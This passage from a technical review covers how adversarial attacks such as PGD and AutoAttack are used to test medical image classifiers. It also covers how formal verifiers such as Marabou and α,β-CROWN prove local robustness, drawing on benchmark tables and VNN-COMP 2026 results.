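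Because the lead in this example is a linear function, a single step of two levels from the original image would have reached the same point. Taking one step like this is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so one large step can overshoot. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, attacked a ResNet-18 that grades diabetic eye disease. FGSM left it 9.2% accurate at a radius of 4/255 but 20.4% accurate at 8/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger set of allowed images contains the smaller one, so FGSM must have missed successful attacks at 8/255. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.4% at 4/255 and 0.0% at 8/255.

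Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found that the runs ended far apart but with similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

### Combining attacks

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search may still break an image that survives. Adding attacks can lower this bound if the tester counts an image as broken when any of the attacks breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 images and another breaks 35, with 15 in common. Together they break 60, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. The stronger attack alone would give an upper bound of 60%.

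AutoAttack is a standard combination, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built so that the user has no settings to tune:

- *APGD with cross-entropy* is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the radius and halves them when progress slows, restarting from the best point so far.
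- *APGD with a targeted loss* tries to push the image into each of up to nine specific wrong classes.
- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- *Square Attack* changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works when gradients are useless.

The second loss fixes a weakness of cross-entropy. Take the X-ray with scores of 2.1, 1.3 and 0.4, and multiply all scores by 1,000. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of effusion is now so close to 1 that the computer stores the gradient as zero. PGD then never moves, and the network looks perfectly robust. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

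DLR = −(2.1 − 1.3) / (2.1 − 0.4) ≈ −0.47.

Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves this unchanged. But the formula requires at least three classes, and the targeted version requires at least four. Many medical tasks have only two classes, so a report should state which of the four attacks ran.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published classifiers with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but two, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. A stronger attack can also change which classifier ranks higher. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust classifiers of everyday photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, one scored 48.4% and another 46.0%, but under AutoAttack the first scored 42.4% and the second 43.1%.

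### Adversarial training and a medical benchmark

The first medical studies mainly showed that attacks work. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) ran ten attacks on two networks, and the gradient-based attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Another early study also reached 100% with PGD on a pneumothorax classifier. A 100% success rate does not show whether a network is slightly or very fragile.

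Later benchmarks compare networks trained to resist attacks. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each batch of training images with PGD and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to classify the attacked versions correctly:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [max over x' in S(x) of L(θ, x', y)].

Dong and colleagues compared five variants of adversarial training. PGD-AT is the basic method. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images. MPAdvT was designed for medical images, while MART and HAT come from research on everyday photographs. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy in classifying four grades of eye disease (Messidor, 240 test images) and three kinds of skin lesion (ISIC 2017), first on clean images and then under AutoAttack.

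| Training | Eye, clean | Eye, 2/255 | Eye, 8/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, 2/255 | Skin, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| PGD-AT | 46.7% | 41.3% | 28.3% | 52.0% | 43.7% | 20.9% |
| TRADES | 44.6% | 36.3% | 12.5% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 12.7% |
| MART | 42.5% | 41.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 41.1% | 14.0% |
| MPAdvT | 47.3% | 43.0% | 29.8% | 52.8% | 43.8% | 22.5% |
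| HAT | 46.7% | 37.5% | 1.7% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training clearly improves robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 10 points. The best method depends on the perturbation radius. On skin lesions, for example, HAT ranks first at 2/255 and last at 8/255.

None of the six networks reached 50% accuracy at 8/255 on the two-class version of either task. A classifier that always names the more common class would score at least 50% at any radius, so MART's 49.2% on eye images is a weaker result than it first appears.

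The choice of network also affects robustness. HAT's accuracy on the four eye grades at 8/255 was 1.7% with ResNet-18, 43.9% with the much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10 and 27.5% with MobileNetV2. Dong and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust, but size cannot explain HAT's failure with ResNet-18, because MobileNetV2 is smaller.

On chest X-rays with 14 findings, an ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.710 to 0.117 under a PGD attack of radius 8/255. Training against attacks of that radius raised it to 0.355, which is still worse than chance. Training at 4/255 gave 0.304 but improved the clean AUROC to 0.736. This gain is unusual because adversarial training generally lowers clean accuracy, as *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes.

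In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested networks on five MedMNIST datasets using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255. Ordinary networks kept at most 0.04% accuracy and adversarially trained ones kept 57% to 74%, though the images were only 32 × 32 pixels. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports the same contrast in vision-language models. Ordinary fine-tuned medical models fell to about 25–26% accuracy under PGD, while adversarially fine-tuned ones held up well.

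### Chest X-rays and the choice of metric

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, reviewed 16 earlier studies. Each used only one chest X-ray dataset, and nine used only one network design. The team then used images from three datasets to attack networks that report up to 18 findings.

Because an X-ray can show several findings, k-robust accuracy measures the fraction of the k true findings that are among the network's k most probable findings after an attack. If the true findings are effusion, edema and nodule, and the network's top three after the attack are edema, effusion and pneumonia, the score for k = 3 is two thirds.

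One test attacked NIH images with 25 steps of PGD at 1/255. For k = 1, the network trained on NIH images was the most robust, at 15.4% on average, about ten times the figure for the network trained on CheXpert. For k = 3, a network trained on three merged collections was the most robust, at 35.6%. The paper's conclusion that merging datasets makes networks less robust therefore doesn't hold for k = 3.

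Scores also depended on the test images. A network trained on the Spanish PadChest collection reached 53.59% for k = 3 on PadChest images, more than three times the score of the NIH network on the same images. Of the two network designs, ResNet was more robust on PadChest and DenseNet on NIH.

Ghamizi and colleagues also directed attacks at findings that rarely occur with the true one, since confusing unrelated diseases is more dangerous. This lowered the merged-data network's score for k = 3 from 32.12% to 11.12%. Testing only with attacks that aim for any error can therefore overstate a network's robustness to the most dangerous ones.

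### How a test goes wrong

An attack that takes too few steps can miss the worst input. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) used 20 steps of 0.0015 at a radius of 0.03. Since 20 × 0.0015 = 0.03, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge only if its gradient never changes sign. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to check that the result stays the same. In the Luxembourg study, the score for k = 1 rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the radius grew, and Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few. Another possible explanation is that the attack raised the total loss over 18 findings without displacing the top one.

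Some defences hide the gradient that PGD needs. For example, if software rounds each pixel's grey level to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress, even though counterexamples may exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on missing, random or unusable gradients. MedRDF, a medical defence in Dong and colleagues' survey, adds noise to several copies of an image, denoises them and takes a majority vote. To test it, one has to attack the whole procedure, average the gradient over many noise draws and replace the vote with a smooth approximation.

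One warning sign is a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. For HAT on the four eye grades at 8/255, the gradient-free Square Attack left 6.3% accuracy and the gradient-based PGD left 11.3%. Square Attack also beat PGD on the ordinary two-class eye network at 1/255 (13.3% against 21.3%), but probably because PGD's step, which was as large as the whole radius, was too coarse.

A defence can pass checks for gradient obfuscation and still be vulnerable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a popular list of five signs of gradient obfuscation misses some cases. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to design attacks against their own work.

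Researchers commonly set the attack radius to 4/255 or 8/255 because earlier work on everyday photographs did. At 8/255, an attack can erase the faint nodule described earlier, and the network is then marked wrong for missing it. Smaller radii are often enough to expose a problem. For example, the ordinary eye network's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 6.7% at 1/255. A curve of accuracy against radius is more useful than accuracy at a single radius.

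The effect of a radius depends on how preprocessing scales the pixels. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, rescaled images to run from −1 to 1. If an attack applies a radius of 8/255 after that step, each pixel can change by at most four grey levels instead of eight. A more serious problem with their comparison of seven networks and seven attacks is that they used networks pretrained on everyday photographs without training them on the medical tasks, and counted every misclassified altered image as a success. Such networks would get most of the unaltered images wrong too, so success rates near 100% are little evidence that the attacks caused the errors.

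### Are attacks a realistic threat?

Dong and colleagues name insurance fraud as a possible motive for an attack, but concede that it can be hard to imagine how anyone would carry one out. Ghamizi and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker would have access to a particular hospital's model and data. An insider who can alter images could perhaps alter the written report more easily.

An attacker without access to the target network can build the altered images on a different network and hope they also fool the target, but this works less well. When Dong and colleagues used MobileNetV2 to attack the ordinary eye network, its four-grade accuracy fell from 50.0% to 41.3% at 1/255 and to 18.7% at 8/255. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) says that transferable attacks designed for everyday photographs leave distortions that clinicians can easily see. It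 then presents a transferable attack on medical vision-language models that keeps the changes imperceptible, so clinicians can't be relied on to notice altered images.

Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks are worth running even if no attacker exists, because if a thorough search finds no failure, accidental changes are unlikely to cause one. That argument only covers changes inside the perturbation set, and most acquisition faults lie far outside it. Even the mildest brightening in the earlier example changed a pixel by 12 levels. Separate tests are needed to determine whether resistance to attacks also protects against larger natural changes.

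Mouton and colleagues showed that networks rely on faint patterns that an attack can easily reverse. They altered training images by at most 4/255 so that a network classified each one as a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained only on them still scored 59.24% on the original test set of PathMNIST, a colon tissue dataset, where guessing gives 11%. It had therefore learned much of the task from the faint patterns alone.

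If simulated faults also destroy these patterns, adversarial training should help against the faults. It raised average balanced accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on MedMNIST-C's altered colon tissue images, and from 27.72% to 60.90% on the retinal OCT images. It helped on all five datasets except PneumoniaMNIST. But Mouton and colleagues did not compare it with training on ordinary image changes, which might have helped as much. Chuah and colleagues found no benefit from adversarial training on rotated, tilted and blurred X-rays.

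There is even less evidence from real changes. On PathMNIST's unaltered test images, which come from another clinical centre, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. Without both networks' scores at the original centre, it is impossible to tell how much of that gap is due to the change of centre. Attacks at these radii are a poor measure of ordinary networks' sensitivity to natural changes, because nearly all these networks score close to zero under attack, however well they handle blur or a new scanner.

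## Proving that no input in a given range changes the answer

A verifier computes with ranges of values instead of single images, so it can prove that a perturbation set contains no counterexamples, which an attack cannot do. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every case when given enough time.

### One verification job from start to finish

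For example, a network might read chest X-rays of 28 × 28 pixels and score effusion, no finding and pneumonia, in that order. It diagnoses effusion on one X-ray, and a tester wants to know whether any change to the image within an L-infinity radius of 2/255 alters that diagnosis.

The tester first exports the network as an ONNX file, a standard format that stores the layers and weights and that ordinary software can run. The property goes into a separate text file in VNN-LIB, the common language for such queries. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define its new version in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. After a line with the version number, the file for this X-ray would read:

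```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [784])
  (declare-output Y float32 [3]))

; first pixel: grey level 120, plus or minus 2
(assert (>= X[0] 0.462745))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.478432))
; ... two such lines for each of the other 783 pixels ...

; failure: another class scores at least as high as effusion
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The two limits are 118/255, rounded down, and 122/255, rounded up, so the file covers the whole intended range. If a pixel is so close to black or white that its range would extend below 0 or above 1, the limit on that side is 0 or 1 instead. If the hospital's software normalises pixels before they reach the exported network, the limits need the same normalisation.

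The last line describes the failure, which is the opposite of what the tester hopes to prove. The verifier looks for an input that satisfies every assertion, so its answers can seem back to front:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| unsat (unsatisfiable) | No such input exists, so the network is locally robust at this X-ray |
| sat (satisfiable) | The verifier found a counterexample and prints it |
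| unknown, or a timeout | The question is still open |

The command to run Marabou, an established open-source verifier, is the program's name followed by the two files, as Isac (2026) shows in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. A test on 100 X-rays needs 100 property files, which a short script can write.

Many older queries use VNN-LIB 1.0. Roy and colleagues explain that this version never had a formal syntax, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It also lacked number types, which left it unclear whether a proof concerned exact arithmetic or the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Version 2.0 fixes the syntax and requires a type for every input and output. It can also describe several networks at once, so a manufacturer could check whether an updated network gives the same diagnosis as the old one on every image in S(x).

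The tester specifies the ONNX file when starting the verifier, not in the declaration, so the same property file works for a retrained network. ONNX itself has no formal definition yet and keeps changing, so Roy and colleagues stress that testers should record the versions of both formats.

### The methods on one small function

Most image networks consist largely of weighted sums and the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Weighted sums are easy to analyse, but ReLU makes the analysis difficult because it follows one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones.

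Suppose a value x inside a network can range from −1 to 2 over the perturbation set, and the margin is

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3.

The prediction cannot change if y is always above zero. We can check this by hand here. For negative x, y = 0.3 − 0.5x, and for positive x, y = 0.3 + 0.5x, so the lowest value is 0.3, at x = 0. The methods below are meant to prove the same thing for networks with thousands of neurons.

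*Constraint solving* treats the query as a list of conditions. The solver Reluplex (2017) and its successor Marabou work this way. If f stands for ReLU(x), the conditions are −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, f ≥ 0, y = f − 0.5x + 0.3, the negated property y ≤ 0, and f = ReLU(x). All except the last are linear, so linear programming can solve them quickly.

1. The solver ignores f = ReLU(x) and finds a solution to the rest, such as x = 2, f = 0 and y = −0.7.
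2. It checks the condition it ignored. ReLU(2) is 2, not 0, so this is not a real counterexample.
3. It splits the query into two cases. If x ≤ 0, then f = 0 and y is at least 0.3. If x ≥ 0, then f = x and y is again at least 0.3.
4. Both cases contradict y ≤ 0, so the answer is "unsat" and the property holds.

If the solution in step 2 had passed the check, it would have been a counterexample. Isac's version also includes the condition f ≥ x, which is true of every ReLU. Since f is then at least 0 and at least x, it is at least their average, 0.5x. That gives y ≥ 0.3 without a split. But in a network with many layers, false solutions usually remain and the solver has to split.

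*Mixed-integer programming* replaces the two cases with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If x lies between l and u, these four conditions describe ReLU exactly:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ x, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force f = 0 when a = 0 and f = x when a = 1. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi then minimises y and returns 0.3. This minimum is more informative than a yes or no because it shows how much margin remains.

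Such optimisers begin by letting a take fractional values, which makes the result of this step depend heavily on the limits l and u. With l = −1 and u = 2, this step allows f to be as high as 0.67 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. With l = −100 and u = 200, it allows 66.7. Tight limits on every neuron are therefore computed first, and the next three methods can supply them.

*Interval bounds* are the cheapest. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible value is

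b + Σᵢ (wᵢlᵢ if wᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise wᵢuᵢ),

where b is the constant term and each input lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and −0.5x lies between −1 and 0.5. Adding the lowest values gives y ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is valid but useless here. It combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with −0.5x = −1, which requires x = 2. Interval arithmetic loses track of the fact that both terms depend on the same x, and the error grows from layer to layer.

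*Linear relaxation* keeps that connection. CROWN and DeepPoly, published in 2018 and 2019, enclose each ReLU between two straight lines:

kx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any k from 0 to 1.

The verifier finds a lower bound on the margin by working backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative, until only the input pixels are left. The lower bound is the lowest value of the resulting expression over the pixel ranges, which is easy to compute because the expression is linear.

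In the example, the lower line gives y ≥ (k − 0.5)x + 0.3. With k = 0 the lowest value is −0.7, at x = 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With k = 1 it is −0.2, at x = −1. CROWN and DeepPoly normally choose k = 1 when the range extends further above zero than below it, as it does here, so they would return −0.2 and fail to prove the property. (The upper line does better. It gives y ≤ 1.3, which is the true maximum, whereas intervals give 2.8.)

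*Optimised slopes* solve this problem by searching for a better k. For a given k, the bound is the smaller of 2k − 0.7 and 0.8 − k, which is highest at k = 0.5, where it equals the exact minimum of 0.3. The method α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all neurons together by gradient ascent. If the search starts at k = 1 and lowers k by 0.1 at each step, the bound rises from −0.2 to −0.1, 0 and then 0.1, and the search can stop because this proves y is positive. Every k from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so an unfinished search can't produce a false proof.

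*Branch and bound* is the next step when even the best slopes leave the bound below zero. It splits the problem into parts, computes a bound for each, and splits again any part that is still unresolved. Splitting the example at x = 0 makes ReLU a straight line on each side, and the bound is then 0.3 on both sides.

In a real network, x is a combination of many pixels, so "x ≥ 0" is not a simple limit on any one pixel. The β-CROWN method includes such a condition in the bound itself. For x ≥ 0, the margin is y = 0.5x + 0.3. If the verifier still used the full range of x from −1 to 2, it would get a lower bound of −0.2. But when x ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, βx is never negative, so subtracting it from the margin still gives a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, this bound is y ≥ 0.5x + 0.3 − 0.5x = 0.3.

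| Method | Lower bound on y | Proves y > 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.7 | No |
| Lower line with k = 0 | −0.7 | No |
| Lower line with k = 1 | −0.2 | No |
| Optimised slope, k = 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Split at x = 0, linear bounds | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.3 | Yes |

Some verifiers split the input ranges instead of the neurons. This also works in the example, even with plain intervals. On the half from −1 to 0.5, they give y ≥ 0.05, which proves that y is positive there. On the half from 0.5 to 2, they give only y ≥ −0.2, but splitting that half at 1.25 gives lower bounds of 0.175 and 0.55, so three pieces are enough. Splitting input ranges is practical for a network with five inputs, but splitting neurons is usually better for an X-ray with 784 or 50,176 pixels.

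### Why exact answers can take so long

A verifier needs to split a ReLU into cases only if the ReLU's input can be both negative and positive over the perturbation set. Each such ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them allow about a billion combinations, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let the verifier rule out most of these combinations in large groups.

Probably no algorithm can avoid this growth for every network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that exact verification is NP-complete even for simple networks. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would lead to fast methods for all of them.

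One of these problems is deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause as 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 only if a and b are false and c is true. Other neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The resulting network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every problem of this kind quickly.

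A proof can also be much harder to check than a counterexample, because it may have to account for a huge number of cases.

The computation a proof needs depends on the radius, the network's depth and width, and how it was trained. Baninajjar and colleagues report results for networks that read handwritten digits. ERAN, a tool based on DeepPoly, proved a network with two layers of 50 neurons robust on 90.5% of images at a radius of 0.01, 22.5% at 0.03 and 0.5% at 0.07. For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, it proved 22.5% at 0.01. SafeDeep, a more precise tool, proved 73% for the larger network at that radius, but took an average of 240 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 seconds for the smaller network. ERAN's loose bounds therefore accounted for most of its failures to prove the larger network robust at 0.01.

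### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, the annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The teams chose from cloud computers of equal cost, and the organisers ran the tools. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. On each set of problems, the best tool scored 100 and the others scored proportionally.

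The penalty can outweigh many correct answers. On one set of 1,080 problems, NeuralSAT solved 963 but gave 86 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its total was −3,270 points, which counted as zero.

The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The table shows the five leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that the organisers can use as a baseline.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
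|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it finished ahead of verifiers with years of work behind them.

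SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Branch and bound probably explains much of that difference, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and did not produce results on every set. A simple tool may therefore be enough to show that a network is fragile, but proving that a network is robust usually takes a stronger verifier.

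The largest network was VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and classifies everyday photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties. The table lists this result with others from the same tool.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
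| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, 1-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems undecided. Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so the inputs to most neurons keep the same sign. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change by 1/255, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines.

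The TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks are closer to what a medical developer might want to verify, but these results do not carry over directly. Their developers used CROWN bounds during training, which makes later proofs easier. However, the problem sets leave out images that plain CROWN can already prove robust, so the provably robust share of all test images could be higher than the table suggests.

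A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties of the transformers, far more than the overall winner. This result needs caution because no other tool found a counterexample to any of the properties, so the scoring could not have exposed a false proof. The set's creators had removed problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

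None of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe uses medical images or signals. The closest is a set of two sentence classifiers, one of which sorts questions to medical chatbots so that a system could screen them for safety. The creators rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted the versions to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier had to prove that every point in the box belonged to the same class. It found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties across both networks. Many points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample is not necessarily a question that the network would misclassify. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

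### Choosing a verifier

The best evidence that the choice of tool matters comes from König, Bosman and colleagues (2023), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*. They ran five complete verifiers on 79 networks for digits and small photographs, with 100 images per network, an L-infinity radius of 0.012 and up to an hour per image on one processor core. For ordinary ReLU networks, the numbers solved out of 2,500 were:

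| Verifier | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Verinet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |
| At least one of the five | 1,913 | 972 |
| All five | 42 | 0 |

nnenum came second on digits and last on photographs. Neurify's weak result on digits was mostly a matter of compatibility, since it could not read the image format that many of those networks used. Splitting the hour between the two most useful tools raised the total from 1,799 to 1,817 on digits and from 915 to 963 on photographs. These are modest gains, but they required no extra computing time.

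*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König et al., 2024) extended the study and again found no single best verifier, including among tools that run on graphics processors. In the 2026 results, however, α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 sets. It still missed problems that other tools solved. For example, Vibecheck found one more counterexample on TinyImageNet.

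A tester can reasonably start with α,β-CROWN and give undecided images to a second tool that uses a different method. PyRAT and NNV, for instance, represent ranges of values with geometric shapes called zonotopes and star sets. The network's design may limit the choice of tools. Bright, another 2026 entrant, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, so a developer should check which operations a verifier supports before settling on a design.

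### Proofs for seizure and heartbeat detectors

Baninajjar and colleagues took a different approach and changed the networks to suit the verifiers. They call the results verification-friendly neural networks. The change comes after training, which proceeds as usual. Their method then goes through the finished network layer by layer and looks for new weights that are as small as possible:

minimise Σ|w| + Σ|b|

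over the weights w and constants b of one layer. For every example in a validation set, the new layer must meet three conditions:

- Each ReLU stays on the same side of zero as before.
- Each output of the layer stays within a chosen tolerance of its old value.
- The network still predicts the same class.

The first condition fixes every ReLU to one straight line, so the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Many weights become exactly zero.

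Small weights make verification easier because they keep each neuron's range narrow. If every input can move by up to ε, a weighted sum can move by up to ε × Σ|w|. For example, if ε is 0.2, the value of a neuron with 100 weights of size 0.1 can move by 2 in either direction. If 60 of those weights become zero, it can move by only 0.8. A narrower range is less likely to cross zero, so the verifier has fewer difficult neurons to handle.

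The main medical results use a tolerance of zero, so every layer must produce exactly the same outputs as before on the validation examples. Many sets of weights can meet this requirement because a neuron often has more weights than there are validation examples. Networks with these different weights can behave differently on data from new patients, or on new data from the same patient.

Baninajjar and colleagues tested the method on the personalised networks for seizures and irregular heartbeats introduced earlier. Each seizure network takes 2,048 input values, which cover four seconds of recording from two pairs of electrodes. Each heartbeat network takes 320, which cover just under a second. Both kinds are small, with one or two convolutional layers and a final hidden layer of 40 neurons.

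| | Seizures (CHB-MIT) | Heartbeats (MIT-BIH) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 23 | 14 |
| Largest radius tested | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy, original networks | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, verification-friendly | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy, simple pruning | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Largest gain in proofs, ERAN | 9 times | 34 times |
| Largest gain in proofs, SafeDeep | 24 times | 30 times |

The gains are multiples of the number of inputs that the tool could prove robust on the original networks, at the radius where the method helped most. The largest gain on handwritten digits was 76 times, as the number of images proved robust rose from 1 (0.5%) to 76 (38%) out of 200. That is a real improvement, but the multiple is so large mainly because the starting point was one image.

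Simple pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, helped much less. When Baninajjar and colleagues pruned the seizure networks until they had as many zeros as the verification-friendly ones, accuracy fell to 68.4%.

The seizure networks lost 3.2 points of accuracy, while the heartbeat networks lost none. A likely reason is that the seizure validation sets were smaller, with about 50 examples per patient compared with about 120 for heartbeats. Baninajjar and colleagues warn that a validation set that is small relative to the network can reduce accuracy. The accuracy figure does not show whether the loss came from false alarms or missed seizures, which a clinic would need to know.

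An exact check with Marabou on the smallest digit network suggests that the networks became both more robust and easier to analyse. For each of 200 images, Marabou tested whether a perturbation could lead to each of the nine wrong digits, giving 1,800 queries with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Result | Original network | Verification-friendly network |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 41 | 1,237 |
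| Counterexample | 805 | 275 |
| Timeout | 954 | 288 |

In 269 cases, Marabou found a counterexample for the original network but proved the new one robust, so the network's behaviour had improved. In another 927, Marabou timed out on the original network and proved the new one robust, so the original may have been robust too. Baninajjar and colleagues did not run this check on the medical networks.

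Using a better verifier can sometimes help almost as much as changing the network. On the digit network with eight layers of 200 neurons, changing the network raised ERAN's share of proofs from 22.5% to 80%. Switching from ERAN to SafeDeep without changing the network raised the share to 73%, and making both changes raised it to 90%. Some of the medical gains may therefore reflect the limits of the two tools, so it would be worth running a current verifier on the original heartbeat and seizure networks.

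These proofs have limited relevance to patients because the perturbation set allows each of the 320 or 2,048 values to change independently, whereas a loose electrode or a moving patient shifts many neighbouring values together.

### Progress since 2023

Verifiers have improved considerably since the first version of that work appeared in 2023. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has been used to test them since Reluplex. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

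Tools can also now handle more kinds of network. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region, is common in medical networks, including the seizure detectors. In König and colleagues' 2023 tests, only Marabou could handle ReLU networks with max pooling, and it solved 5 of 400 problems on digits and none of 100 on photographs. In 2026, four tools each proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, which uses max pooling. The properties differ from those tested in 2023, so the results don't measure speed, but they show that max pooling no longer rules out a proof.

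*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. According to the review, the field's main gaps still include difficulty scaling to large and complex models and a lack of validation in real settings.

Even networks trained for provable robustness remain hard to verify. One set in the 2026 competition came from six such networks for small photographs. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 cases. A wide network at a radius of 2/255 had the highest undecided share, 14.3%. A narrower version had 6.6% undecided and more images proved robust (66.0% against 60.3%), but its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower (83.5% against 85.4%). A medical developer who wants proofs should therefore compare several network sizes by both accuracy and the share of images proved robust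 before fixing the design.

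## Describing exposure and scanner changes for a verifier

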